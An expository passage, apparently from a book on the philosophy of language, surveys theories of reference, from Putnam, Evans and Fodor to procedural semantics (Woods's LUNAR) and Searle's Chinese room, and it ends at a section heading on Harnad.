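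Putnam argues that "water" already applied only to H2O in 1750, and not to XYZ as well until chemists narrowed it. When people point at a glass and say "this liquid is called water", they assume that the stuff in the glass is the same liquid as most of what their community calls water, and they will withdraw the definition if it turns out to be gin. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid can take any amount of research. So an Earth speaker of 1750 who called a sample of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken by a standard she already accepted. The argument depends on crediting her with that standard, so it will not persuade anyone who thinks she just meant the clear drinkable stuff in rivers.

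Oscar₂ can't be an exact physical copy of Oscar₁, because human bodies are largely water. Putnam says that his stories do not depend on exact copies, and he gives another example that doesn't involve a second planet. He reports that he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concepts of the two are exactly the same, yet when he says "elm" he means elms. He concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head."

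Putnam argues that speakers divide the work of language. People who wear or sell gold rings can talk about gold, even if they can't test for it, because their community includes people who can. This helps with the determinacy test, since a speaker whose own knowledge fits elms and beeches equally well can rely on experts who can tell them apart. But like Kripke's causal chains, this account explains one person's reference by appeal to other people's.

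The view that what a person means depends partly on things outside her is called externalism. The linguist Noam Chomsky, for one, rejects Putnam's conclusion, so the philosopher Sarah Sawyer exaggerates when she says in the New Statesman (2025) that "we're all externalists now."

### Madagascar and the glass of water

The causal-chain theory has difficulty explaining names whose referents change by accident. The British philosopher Gareth Evans gave the standard example in 1973. "Madagascar" was originally a name for part of the African mainland. According to *Proper name change* (1998), Marco Polo applied it to the island, wrongly thinking he was following local usage. He intended to use the name as others did, so he met Kripke's condition, and his use should have referred to the mainland. Since we got the name from him, our use should too, but it refers to the island.

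Evans also imagined a nurse who accidentally switches two newborn babies after their mothers have named them. Nobody ever finds out, and each child grows up with the other's name. It would be absurd to say that everyone who has known them since has been using both names wrongly.

According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans agreed with Kripke that a correct account of names must have a causal part, but thought the causal theory needed amending. He amended it by considering where the information that speakers associate with a name comes from. "Madagascar" refers to the island because the island is the main source of what people who use the name believe about Madagascar. Sainsbury (2025) reports that most discussions of proper names still cite Evans's paper. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) dates the decisive shift in the name's reference to the sixteenth century and compares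 the case with Gödel's, using the distinction between beliefs about a particular thing and beliefs about whatever fits a description. Sailors who had been to the island had beliefs about that particular place, whereas the layman who knows of Gödel only as the author of a theorem has no comparable contact with Schmidt.

The baptism raises a problem of its own. Someone who points at a glass and says "let's call this water" is pointing at a liquid, a drink, a transparent thing, a sample of H₂O and the contents of one particular glass. Neither her pointing nor her causal connection to the stuff determines which of these she is naming, since she is causally connected to all of them. Philosophers call this the qua problem, from the Latin for "as", because she has to name the stuff as a liquid, as a drink or as something else.

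Putnam's definition avoids the difficulty by including the word "liquid", or relying on context to make it clear, and by having speakers look for whatever is the same liquid as the sample. But "liquid" and "same" then need meanings before "water" can get one. A speaker without the word "liquid" must at least think of the stuff as a liquid, and that thought needs explaining. Kripke suggests that naming by pointing may be a case of naming by description. If so, the description theory is right about baptisms, and the causal theory still faces the determinacy and regress tests at the moment of naming.

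### Tarski's definition and Field's complaint

Kripke didn't think it a defect that his picture takes some reference for granted. He had some sympathy with Bishop Butler's maxim that everything is what it is and not another thing, and suspected that attempts to analyse reference in wholly different terms usually fail. Hartry Field, an American philosopher, argued in 1972 that a scientific view of the world needs such an analysis. He was criticising the definition of truth that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski published in 1933.

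Tarski showed how to define "true" for a formal language without using any word like "true", "means" or "refers" in the definition. Suppose a small language has two names, "Venus" and "Mars", two predicates, "is hot" and "is red", and the word "and". The definition has three steps:

1. A name n denotes an object x if and only if n is "Venus" and x is Venus, or n is "Mars" and x is Mars.
2. A predicate P applies to an object x if and only if P is "is hot" and x is hot, or P is "is red" and x is red.
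3. A sentence made of a name and a predicate is true if and only if the predicate applies to what the name denotes, and a sentence that joins two others with "and" is true if and only if both of them are true.

For each sentence of the language, these steps yield a statement such as "'Venus is hot' is true if and only if Venus is hot". Tarski required this of any adequate definition of truth. To handle "all" and "some", he defined what it is for a sequence of objects to satisfy a formula that contains variables. The result is a compositional semantics.

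Field accepted the third step but objected to the first two because they are lists, and a list of what each name denotes doesn't explain what denoting is. He compared them to a definition of valence that only lists each element with its valence. Valence is the number that describes how an element combines. The definition would be correct for every element on the list, but if nothing more could be said, valence would have no explanation in physics. Chemists needed, and eventually got, an account of atomic structure that explained why each element has the valence it does. Tarski's list, like the programmer's table for HOT, doesn't explain why its pairings hold.

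The alternative was to accept that facts about meaning are basic and have no explanation. Field called this view "semanticalism". *Coping with informational atomism* (Jacob, 2020) describes it as disreputable among philosophers who think that everything in nature is ultimately physical. Field hoped that something like Kripke's causal chains would replace the lists. The chains can do that only if somebody also explains the intention to use a name as others do.

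Some philosophers reply that no replacement is needed. On their view, "true" and "refers" are just convenient devices. Calling "Venus is hot" true is a way of saying that Venus is hot, and there is no more to reference than facts such as that "Venus" refers to Venus. Field later moved towards this position. If it is right, the three tests look misguided, because they require an explanation of a relation that has no underlying nature.

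### Information and the disjunction problem

The American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content without starting from anyone's intentions. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981) he defined information in terms of probability. A signal carries the information that something is F if the probability that it is F is 1 given the signal and what the receiver already knows, but less than 1 without the signal. A ringing doorbell carries the information, for someone indoors, that a person is at the door if, wired as it is, it never rings otherwise. As Jacob puts it, a mental symbol carries information about a property if it is a law of nature that instances of the property cause the symbol to occur.

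Dretske's account passes the regress test but has trouble with error. Suppose the symbol HORSE occurs in somebody's head a hundred times, ninety-five times because she sees a horse and five times because she sees a cow on a dark night. When the symbol occurs, the probability that there is a horse is 0.95, so the symbol does not carry that information, because Dretske's definition requires a probability of 1. The probability that there is a horse or a cow at night is 1. If the symbol means what it carries information about, then it means "horse or cow at night", and she was right all hundred times. This is the same quarter-or-slug problem that Dennett's vending machine raises, and the account fails both the misrepresentation test and the determinacy test for the same reason.

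Dretske's first solution was to distinguish a learning period, in which a teacher corrects the learner until only horses produce the symbol, from later use, in which mistakes can happen. Fodor objected that nothing in nature marks the end of the learning period, and that a cow seen at night during the lessons would also have produced the symbol. Dretske and others, including Ruth Millikan, turned to the idea that a symbol means what it has the function of indicating.

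Fodor wanted to explain a symbol's content without appealing to functions or to its owner's other beliefs. He thought that if content depended on those beliefs, no two people would share a concept, psychology could have no general laws, and relativism, which he said he hated, would follow. He needed a theory on which someone could have the concept HORSE whatever her other concepts or beliefs.

Fodor's solution is to compare a symbol's causes. Horses cause HORSE, and so do cows at night, but cows at night do so only because people mistake them for horses. If horses stopped causing HORSE, cows at night would stop too. If cows at night stopped causing it, perhaps because of better lighting, horses would still cause it. The cow connection therefore depends on the horse connection, but not the other way round. Fodor calls this asymmetric dependence, and proposes that a symbol means the kind of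 thing whose connection with it doesn't depend on the others. Errors are then occurrences of the symbol caused through a dependent connection.

### Putnam's reply to Fodor

Putnam examines Fodor's theory in the lecture *A Theory of Reference*. He first asks how to tell which way the dependence runs. Both cats and pictures of cats lead people to say "cat". If cats didn't, it would probably be because the word meant something else, and then pictures of cats wouldn't either, as Fodor's theory requires. But if pictures of cats stopped leading people to say "cat", the likeliest reason might be that most people no longer knew what cats looked like. Cats would then stop leading people to say it too, so the dependence would run both ways.

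Putnam suggests that Fodor could claim only that cats *sometimes* cause people to say "cat". This would be true even if most people forgot what cats look like, because some biologists would remember. But this creates a problem with another of Putnam's examples. Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people pretending to be soldiers. If the claim is only that impostors sometimes do this, then breaking the connection between impostors and the word requires a world in which no impostor ever fools anyone. Putnam thinks such a world is further from ours than one in which "soldier" has changed its meaning, and in that second world real soldiers would not cause people to say the word either. So each connection again depends on the other. Fodor could instead claim that impostors *often* cause the word, so that stricter checks on uniforms would be enough to break the connection, but he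 would then lose his defence in the case of the cat pictures.

Other words lack this causal connection. Suppose someone coins "superbillionaire" for a person with at least a hundred billion dollars, and the few people who qualify hide their wealth and never use the word. The word refers to them, although no superbillionaire ever causes anyone to say it. Fodor could restrict his theory to words without definitions. Putnam replies that nobody can find out which words have definitions without first interpreting the language, which Fodor wanted to avoid by fixing the reference of each word separately. The word "witch" raises a different problem, because there are no witches to cause anyone to use it.

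Putnam's most general objection is to the word "cause". When a pressure cooker explodes because its valve is stuck, a hole in its side would also have prevented the explosion, but nobody would call the absence of a hole the cause. Which factor people single out depends on their interests, and being interested in something is already a way of thinking about it. Fodor could avoid this by counting every contributing factor as a cause. But the past habits of English speakers contribute to every use of "cat". Without those habits, cats would not cause anyone to say "cat", whereas the habits would still shape how people used the word if it meant something else. The link between cats and "cat" would therefore depend on the link between the habits and "cat", and not the reverse, which is the opposite of what Fodor needs. Fodor thinks he can use the ordinary notion of a cause because geologists use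 it. Putnam agrees that geologists may use it, but concludes that geology also relies on human interests.

If Putnam is right about causes, Fodor's theory fails the regress test, and passing that test was its main attraction. Putnam's other examples do less damage to a more modest theory that covers only simple concepts of observable things. Even that theory has trouble with determinacy, as Brook and Stainton (1997) explain in *Fodor's New Theory of Content and Computation*. Whenever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear still on its head, so a symbol that carries information about one carries it about the other. Fodor therefore looked at what speakers will infer. An ear can be part of a rabbit and also part of the front half of a rabbit, but nothing is both a whole rabbit and the front half of one. If a speaker never accepts "that is a rabbit and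 the front half of a rabbit", this suggests that by "rabbit" she means the whole animal. But this method works only if we already know which of her words means "and", and it brings back the relations among symbols that Fodor had wanted to do without.

### Interpreters and speakers

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for a fact that ties each word to its referent. According to the American philosopher Donald Davidson, someone who meets an unknown language has to guess what its words refer to, then adjust the guesses until what its speakers say about their surroundings makes as much sense as possible. A word refers to whatever the best overall interpretation assigns to it. Similarly, Dennett credits beliefs to any system whose behaviour we can reliably predict by treating it as having them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* lists both men among those against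 whom Fodor defended the reality of mental content. Fodor's main evidence was also the success of such predictions, which he thought showed that beliefs and desires are real causes. For example, when a stranger telephones from Arizona and invites him to lecture, a few words are enough to predict that the two of them will meet at an airport days or weeks later. Interpretationists can explain error, since the best interpretation may attribute some false beliefs to the speaker. On the determinacy test, they mostly accept that two interpretations may fit equally well with nothing to decide between them. The regress test is harder for them, because the interpreter's own thoughts need explaining too. They can answer that a person's words mean what they do because someone *could* interpret them that way, whether or not anyone does, but this still explains one mind's meanings by what another could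 understand.

Strawson and Chomsky deny that words refer at all. In 1950 Strawson objected to Russell that referring is something people do with expressions. "The King of France is wise" could be about Louis XIV if said in his reign and Louis XV if said in his, but somebody who says it today fails to refer to anyone, so the question of whether the statement is true does not arise. Chomsky argues that no object in the world has all the properties we attribute to London when we call it polluted, unhappy and badly governed and suggest rebuilding it somewhere else. He also points out that tap water is still water if tea leaves have got into the reservoir, while a chemically identical liquid made with a teabag is tea. This is a problem for Putnam's claim that "water" applies to whatever is the same liquid as the samples. The view that words do not refer fits words such as "this" and "London" well,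 but it has more difficulty with the man who mistook Jones for Smith. The natural explanation of his mistake is that "Smith" is not Jones's name, and if words do not refer, this has to become a claim about how other people use the name. Neither philosopher's view removes the regress, because someone who uses "London" to talk about London is thinking about London, and a theory still has to explain why that thought is about the city.

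## The view that meanings are programs

Some computer scientists proposed that to understand a sentence is to have a program. In 1967 the computer scientist William Woods finished a doctoral thesis at Harvard on how a machine could answer questions about airline timetables. Woods (1978), in *Semantics and Quantification in Natural Language Question Answering*, recalled that he had looked for help more in the philosophy of language than in database design. He called the result procedural semantics. On this view, the meaning of a statement is a procedure for finding out whether it is true, the meaning of a question is a procedure for answering it, and the meaning of a command is a procedure for carrying it out.

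### Why procedures?

Woods took from Rudolf Carnap the idea that to give a sentence's meaning is to give its truth conditions, the circumstances in which it is true. Philosophers could explain how the truth conditions of "snow is white and grass is green" depend on those of its parts, but Woods (1975) complained in *What's in a Link* that most of them took the truth conditions of "snow is white" for granted. Field had made a similar complaint about Tarski's lists three years earlier, but Woods proposed a different remedy. He argued that anyone who knows what "snow is white" means must have stored some effective way of deciding whether it is true.

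Woods had another reason for treating meanings as procedures, which is that meanings can be too large to write out. On one common approach, the meaning of "talk" is a function that picks out the individuals who talk in each possible world. In *Some Computational Aspects of Situation Semantics*, the logician Jon Barwise worked through a toy case with ten individuals and five possible worlds. Each world has 2¹⁰ possible sets of talkers, so "talk" has 2⁵⁰ possible meanings, about a thousand trillion. An adverb such as "rapidly" turns one such meaning into another, so writing out the adverb's meaning would take 2⁵⁰ entries. In a later talk, reproduced on Lotico's *What's in a Link* page, Woods recalled asking himself how a finite head could represent something like this. The only answer he knew was an abstract procedure. For example, a short procedure can test whether any number is even, though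 nobody can list all the even numbers.

### A question about moon rocks

Woods and his colleagues built their best-known system, LUNAR, with support from NASA. It let geologists ask questions in English about the chemistry of the Apollo 11 rocks, using a dictionary of about 3,500 words and a table of 13,000 chemical analyses. At a demonstration in 1971, people could phrase their questions as they liked, provided the questions were about the data and did not include comparisons. LUNAR answered 78% of them correctly. It failed on 12% because of clerical errors, such as mistakes in the dictionary, and on 10% because of serious problems with grammar or meaning.

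Suppose a geologist types "Does every sample contain silicon?" In slightly simplified form, LUNAR deals with it in four steps:

1. A parser works out the grammar. The subject is "every sample", the verb is "contain" and the object is "silicon".
2. A rule for this verb checks that the subject is a kind of sample and that the object is an element, oxide or isotope. It then supplies the pattern (CONTAIN x y). The dictionary provides SIO2, the table's label for silicon, to replace y.
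3. "Every sample" does not name one rock, so the program replaces x with a variable and puts a loop in front:

```
(FOR EVERY X / (SEQ SAMPLES) : T ; (CONTAIN X SIO2))
```

4. The program runs this formula. SEQ fetches the samples one at a time from a list, and T means that there is no further restriction on them. For each sample, CONTAIN looks in the table for silicon. If a sample fails the test, the answer is no. If the list runs out without a failure, the answer is yes.

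The formula is both a sentence in a form of logic and a working program in the language LISP. Ambiguities that trouble logicians become differences in the order of the program's loops. For "Every sample contains some element", the program goes through the samples and searches the elements for each one. For "There is some element that every sample contains", it goes through the elements and checks every sample for each one. A program that can go through the minerals one by one can also count them. Because the semantics is compositional, geologists could ask questions that nobody had planned for.

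LUNAR's procedures, however, operate only on data about the rocks, not on the rocks themselves. Woods explains that a constant such as S10046, the name of a sample, leads to "the appropriate internal object in the computer's model of the world", which is an entry in its data. He also points out that the procedure CONTAIN has the same name as the English verb only because a programmer chose a memorable name. The answers would have been the same if the programmer had called it GLURG.

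Terry Winograd's program of the same period had a similar limit. People conversed with it by teletype about a robot's world, but that world was a simulation on a television screen (Winograd 1973). Winograd later argued, with Fernando Flores, that representation is in the mind of the beholder.

### From databases to a theory of meaning

Procedural semantics has to be less demanding than LUNAR if it is to explain what people know when they know a language. LUNAR could deal with "every sample" only because it had a way of listing all the samples. Woods thought that a person needs only a procedure for recognising members of a class to know the meaning of a noun, and only a way of recognising when someone has carried out a command to know the meaning of the command. He also accepted that the procedures would sometimes give no verdict. Some would need historical data that nobody now has, and people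 could only infer what those procedures would have found.

The British psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird applied the idea to the mind in a 1977 paper called "Procedural Semantics". A computer deals with a program in two stages. It first compiles the program, which means translating it from the language the programmer wrote it in into instructions for the machine, and then it executes those instructions. Johnson-Laird proposed that listeners do something similar. A listener compiles a sentence into a mental program and can then decide whether to run it. This explains how the night-shift worker can understand "Is it hot outside?" without going out to look, and how people can understand orders that they refuse to obey. (He later developed a different theory, based on mental models.)

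The American philosopher Patrick Suppes, in *Procedural Semantics*, went further and explained properties in terms of procedures. According to his first proposition, "Properties are abstractions of procedures, just as extensions are abstractions of properties." Two botanists might have different methods of telling whether a flower is a hybrid. If we ignore the differences between methods that test for the same thing, we get the property of being a hybrid. If we then consider only which flowers have the property, we get the extension of "hybrid", which is a set of flowers. So Suppes could keep the logicians' pairing of words with sets, but as a summary of something more detailed.

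Suppes holds that the meaning of "red" is, in its finest detail, the procedure a particular person uses to apply the word in a particular context, so meanings are private. People can still communicate because their procedures can give the same results. He compares them to two programs, of 500 and 550 lines, that take different times to run but always produce the same output. He also describes teaching a child to add a column of figures. The teacher builds the meaning of "Add these numbers" from commands the child already understands, such as "Look at this number" and "Remember the number".

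### Procedures and the three tests

One of Suppes's own examples shows why error is difficult to explain on this view. Smith, who lives in the Northern Hemisphere, asks why water nearly always runs out of basins counterclockwise. Jones explains that the earth's rotation causes it, and Smith is satisfied because the explanation fits his mental picture of the swirling water. Their procedures agree well enough for Smith to understand Jones. But the effect of the earth's rotation is much too weak to control the water in an ordinary basin. The water may turn either way, depending on the shape of the basin and how the water was already moving. Smith and Jones are both wrong because of how water behaves, and comparing their procedures would not reveal the mistake.

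Suppes could answer that watching many basins is a better procedure and would give different results from Smith's. But he would then have to explain why watching basins and picturing them are procedures for the same property. He concedes that nobody has a precise theory of how to abstract properties from procedures.

Putnam's elm example is a problem for Woods's view, because Putnam refers to elms without having a procedure for recognising them. Woods could allow "ask a botanist" as a procedure, but that procedure would depend on what the botanist means by "elm".

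Procedural semantics looks strongest on the regress test. A machine doesn't need to understand an instruction to execute it, so the chain of interpreters seems to end in something mechanical. Fodor attacked this point.

### Fodor's objection

In "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), a reply to Johnson-Laird, Fodor argued that compiling a sentence is translating it. Translating an English sentence into Latin relates two languages to each other but does not explain how either relates to the world. Machine code is another language, so translating English into it leaves the same question open. David Lewis had already objected to theories of this kind. Brian Cantwell Smith, in *Linguistic and Computational Semantics*, reports Lewis's view that translation into an internal notation, which Lewis called "markerese", cannot really count as semantics.

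LUNAR fits this description well. *A Formal Reconstruction of Procedural Semantics* (Fernandes, Ritchie and Moffat, 1995) reports that nobody had given a completely precise definition of what Woods's notation meant, and that the published accounts relied heavily on its implementation in LISP. The paper supplies a definition. Until then, an English question got its meaning from a formula, which in turn got its meaning from what a LISP machine did with it.

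But machine code, unlike Latin, makes a machine do something. Johnson-Laird's account covers executing programs as well as compiling them, so the point about translation doesn't refute it. Fodor had another argument, quoted in Rapaport's *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (2015), that does apply to execution. In an example he took from the philosopher Georges Rey, one computer simulates the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulates a game of chess. Fodor supposes that the internal operation of the first machine "would be identical, step by step, to that of a machine running the other" program. If so, nothing that happens inside the machines makes a symbol stand for a tank in one and a knight in the other.

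Rapaport adds an example from the philosopher Michael Rescorla. A short program finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest number that divides both exactly. It replaces the pair (a, b) with b and the remainder when a is divided by b, and repeats this until the second number is 0. Given 115 and 20, it goes to (20, 15), then (15, 5), then (5, 0), and prints 5, which is correct. But if the people using the machine write their numbers in base thirteen, "115" stands for 187 and "20" stands for 26, whose greatest common divisor is 1. If the machine goes through the same steps with the same numerals, it prints 5 again, which is now wrong. So whether the program has worked depends on which numbers the numerals stand for, not just on the steps.

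Dennett (1991), in *Granny's Campaign for Safe Science*, complained that Fodor treated artificial intelligence unfairly by refuting idealised versions of its theories and showing little interest in the actual models. He also reported that Johnson-Laird accused Fodor in 1978 of demolishing straw men, a charge he considered amply defended. But the case of the war and the chess game does not depend on the details of any model, since it applies to any theory on which a machine's internal operations determine what its symbols are about.

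### What a program does and what it is about

Barwise and Smith both accepted that understanding language involves something computational, but denied that procedures are the whole of meaning. Barwise wrote that "programs are the sorts of things to HAVE meanings, not to BE meanings." The meaning of an adding program is a relation between numbers, and a quite different program can have the same meaning. He thought the same was true of sentences, and that a language is meaningful because it lets people express relations among things in the world.

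Smith distinguishes an expression's procedural consequence, which is what the machine does with it, from its declarative import, which is what it is about. In one of his examples, a LISP expression stores 2 under the name A and then adds 1 to it. The expression is about the number three, but processing it makes the machine return the numeral "3" and also changes what A stands for. What a later expression is about can therefore depend on what the machine did with an earlier one, so Smith thinks that a theory needs to cover both and that neither can replace the other. He also suggests how people came to confuse them. In a program that handles a company's finances, the terms in the program stand for data structures, and the data structures stand for people and money. People can easily mistake an account of the first relation for an account of the second.

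Smith agrees with Fodor that procedural consequence does not determine declarative import. He also defines computers as devices whose workings people understand by treating parts of them as symbols. A calculator is a computer because we take its parts to stand for numbers, and a car is not one because we don't treat its parts that way. He admits that this defines computation in terms of the mind, so computational psychology cannot explain aboutness without presupposing it. If he is right, procedural semantics fails the regress test, because describing something as a program already assumes an interpreter.

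### Designation

Allen Newell and the American psychologist and economist Herbert Simon had proposed in 1976 that an expression designates an object if, given the expression, a system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on it. An operating system that has the name of a file can delete the file or print its contents. By this definition, the name designates the file even if nobody interprets it as a name.

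The definition passes the regress test but does badly on the other two. Given the name S10046, LUNAR can fetch a row of figures, so the name designates the row. But what LUNAR prints also depends on the rock the figures came from, the instruments a chemist used to measure it, and the person who typed the figures in, so by this definition the name designates all of them too. If the typist had entered another rock's figures under S10046 by mistake, LUNAR's answers would have depended on that rock, so the name would have designated it and the answers would have been true of it.

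A stricter rule requires that a system be able to affect the object, but LUNAR cannot affect any rocks, and nobody can affect Napoleon. Newell himself called any machine "a prisoner of its input and output domains", in a line that Rapaport quotes.

### Wilks's defence of relations among symbols

In *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back*, the British computer scientist Yorick Wilks argued that Fodor's own account of words was no better connected to the world. Fodor and Ernest Lepore had criticised the linguist James Pustejovsky's proposal for a dictionary whose entries have a detailed internal structure. They preferred entries such as "the meaning of 'dog' is DOG", where DOG is a simple symbol. Wilks translated such entries into German. *Die Bedeutung von "dog" ist ein Hund* is useful to a German who knows no English, but *Die Bedeutung von "dog" ist DOG* is not. If DOG really is an arbitrary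 symbol, G00971 would do just as well, so Wilks concluded that DOG seems to explain something only because English speakers recognise the word.

Wilks's argument applies Fodor's objection about translation to Fodor's own theory. Fodor believed that people think in an internal language, and the symbols of that language need a link to the world as much as machine code does. He accepted this, and tried to provide the link with his theory of asymmetric dependence. The argument shows that Fodor had the same problem as the procedural semanticists, but it doesn't solve the problem for either of them.

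Wilks himself thinks meaning is "best thought of as other words". He defends rules that connect the meaning of one word to the meanings of its neighbours. For example, wanting something usually means wanting to do whatever people normally do with it, so someone who wants a beer wants to drink it. Fodor and Lepore proposed instead that to want something is to want to have it. Wilks's rule explains more of what listeners understand, and he objects that their proposal fits "I want a rest" only by accident, because having a rest has nothing to do with possession.

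Wilks acknowledges that explaining words by other words is circular, but he doesn't think the circle is vicious, because he holds, following W. V. Quine, that we compare our representations with the world only as wholes. But if Fodor's two machines are identical in every step, they share the same whole system of symbols, which fits the war and the chess game equally well. Comparing that whole system with the world would not tell us whether it is about the war or the game.

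### Procedures that reach the world

Woods answered the charge of translation more directly by distinguishing a procedure from any text that describes it. A procedure is abstract but exists in practice whenever someone or something carries it out. Specifying procedures by what they do on real machines allows them to be "anchored to physics". So the explanation ends with a physical process, whereas Fodor saw only another text that needed translation.

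Whether that process has anything to do with snow or dogs depends on what it is connected to. Suppes thought that human procedures are intrinsically connected to perception and movement, and that in computers of his time these connections were "still artificial, awkward, and difficult". Later researchers built some of these connections. In *Semiotic Schemas* (2005), the computer scientist Deb Roy drew on semiotics and experience with several language-processing robots to connect words to sensing and action. His *A Mechanistic Model of Three Facets of Meaning* (2007) describes a conversational robot that responds to a request by updating the memory that also controls its sensing and movement.

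Fodor's point about translation does not apply to a robot of this kind. If the word "cup" sets off a routine that points a camera, analyses the image and closes a gripper, the routine relates the word to something outside the machine. His point about the war and the chess game is also much weaker here, because a robot that is picking up cups in a kitchen is not equally well described as playing chess. But the routine detects cups by the patterns of light they produce, and a good photograph of a cup produces similar patterns. So the robot has the same problem as Dennett's vending machine, because nothing in the routine itself makes it a routine for finding cups rather than for finding cups and photographs of cups.

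## The view that relations among internal symbols are enough

Wilks thought that we explain words with other words, and that this circularity does no harm. Rapaport, in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind*, defends a similar view, which he calls syntactic semantics. If he is right, a computer could understand language by manipulating symbols in the right way. He claims only that some program could do what minds do, not that the brain is a computer.

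### From two domains to one

Rapaport borrows a distinction that the American philosopher Charles Morris drew in 1938. Syntax, in Morris's sense, is the study of how signs relate to one another, and semantics is the study of how signs relate to the objects they apply to. Syntax therefore covers much more than grammar. Rapaport's argument has four steps:

1. Semantics relates two domains, a set of symbols and the set of things that the symbols mean.
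2. A mind has direct access only to its own internal representatives of the things in the second domain.
3. The symbols are inside the mind as well. For the mind that uses them, the relation between symbols and meanings is therefore a relation between some internal items and others.
4. By Morris's definition, relations within a single set of signs are syntactic. So a system that only manipulates symbols can do semantics.

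Rapaport supports the second step with facts about perception. When someone looks at a pink ice cube, light reaches her retinas and signals travel along the optic nerves to her visual cortex, where neurons fire. Nothing in her head is pink or cubic, but something there represents pinkness and cubicness, and Rapaport thinks she has only this representation to work with. He also argues that nothing outside the head can be the meaning of a word such as "unicorn", and he would rather give "horse" an internal meaning too than treat the two words differently.

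When the night-shift worker reads HOT, certain neurons fire. Others fire when she feels a warm wind or remembers one. On Rapaport's account, she understands the word because her brain connects these two patterns of firing. A computer with a thermometer could connect two data structures in the same way.

Her words need not be about events in her nervous system just because she learns about the weather through them. Someone who can reach a friend only by telephone still talks about the friend, not the telephone. Rapaport does not deny that the ice cube causes neurons to fire, or that some relation holds between the real ice cube and its internal representative, but he thinks we don't need this relation to explain how people think. That leaves unexplained why the internal item represents ice cubes and not lumps of pink glass that look the same.

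Rapaport does have an answer to the regress test. We often understand one thing in terms of another that we already understand, as when we learn a French word through an English one. We must have understood the second thing somehow, so the series has to end. He ends it with a domain that we understand in terms of itself, by getting used to it. For example, a pupil can solve x + 3 = 5 by a rule for moving the 3 to the other side and changing its sign, without thinking of the equation as a balance. This requires no further interpreter. But getting used to something in this way doesn't always make it refer. Chess players get used to their bishops too, and bishops don't refer to anything.

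### Can people with different networks talk to each other?

On Rapaport's theory, a word's meaning for someone depends on its place in the whole network of her words, concepts and beliefs. Philosophers call such theories holistic. Fodor worried that if they were true, no two people would share a concept. He and Lepore listed other consequences that they called "prima facie outlandish", for instance that nobody can translate anything or ever change her mind.

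In *What Did You Mean by That?*, Rapaport accepts that no two people mean quite the same thing, and points out that Bertrand Russell said so in 1918. Russell thought that someone who has walked along Piccadilly means something different by its name from someone who has never been to London. Rapaport's reply is that people still communicate by negotiating. A listener guesses what the speaker means, tests the guess by asking a question or watching for a surprising reply, and then revises it. Small differences that remain do little harm. If two people's networks differed only in one person's belief that a certain object was red, the other might occasionally miss a connotation, but they could still talk.

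Rapaport gives an example from his time as a graduate student in the early 1970s. He and his fellow students heard Richard Routley, who had an Australian accent, lecture on endangered species. They took one of his examples, the "blue wile", to be an imaginary creature in a thought experiment. They realised only after the lecture that he meant the blue whale.

This is a good answer to the charge that holism makes communication impossible, because people do correct one another in this way, but it works less well as an account of reference. Rapaport repeats a story he heard from the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who overheard chemists discussing a molecular structure that puzzled them. He thought they were discussing lattices, a kind of mathematical structure, because everything they said made sense that way. He told them the solution, and they understood it as chemistry. Negotiation could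 not have exposed the misunderstanding, because nobody said anything surprising.

Rapaport grants that he cannot rule out such "crazy interpretations", but he thinks they matter only if they make a practical difference. Yet the chemists were talking about a molecule and de Bruijn was not. A theory of reference has to explain this difference, which would remain even if the conversation had gone on smoothly forever. So Rapaport's theory fails the determinacy test, and he seems willing to accept that.

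### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against the claim that manipulating symbols is enough is a thought experiment in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned, and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, people answer that he didn't, although the story doesn't say so. Schank's programs could also answer such questions, because they stored general information about restaurants.

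Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand back when he receives certain others, identifying the characters only by their shapes. He doesn't know that one batch is a story, another is a set of questions, and the characters he hands back are answers. The rules are so good that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. Searle says that he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese, and that a computer running the same program wouldn't either, because it has nothing that he lacks.

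According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's target is functionalism, the view that what makes something a mental state is its causal role, not its material. His critics often answer that the man in the room is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book and the stored characters, and that the system understands Chinese. Searle replies that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors, and so contain the whole system, but that he would still not understand Chinese, and so nothing in him would.

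That conclusion doesn't follow, since parts of a person can have properties that the person lacks. For example, his heart weighs less than a pound, but he weighs more. Searle's better point is that the English speaker knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the supposed Chinese system has only rules about which shapes follow which. A believer in syntactic semantics would say that those rules encode a rich network, and that understanding is having such a network. But nothing in the network connects any of the characters with hamburgers.

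Some of Searle's critics therefore proposed putting the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle answers that this already concedes that thinking is more than manipulating symbols. He also repeats the thought experiment, now supposing that some of the characters he receives come from the camera and that some of those he hands back move the robot's limbs. He knows nothing about this, and he understands no more than before.

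This reply is weaker than the original argument, because it depends on what the man knows about the connections. On Kripke's picture of names, the stranger in the market refers to Feynman without knowing how the name reached her. If a causal connection can give a symbol its reference, it can do so whether or not anyone inside the robot knows about it. So the man's ignorance of what the characters refer to doesn't show that they refer to nothing. Whether the camera gives them a particular referent is a separate question, which again raises the difficulty of telling cups from photographs of cups.

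Searle, who traces meaning to the causal powers of the brain, compares understanding to photosynthesis, which depends on the chemistry of leaves. He allows that Martians with different chemistry might also understand things, but holds that running a program is not enough. In *The Elimination of Meaning in Computational Theories of Mind*, Schweizer argues that Searle's own account has the same problem. He reads Searle as holding that thoughts are about things because of conscious experience, such as the image of a hamburger Searle can form when he hears the English word. But different things outside the body can produce the same physical state in the brain, and so the same conscious experience. If a program cannot determine what its symbols are about because they fit many interpretations, a conscious image of a hamburger cannot determine what it is about either.

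### Harnad's dictionary

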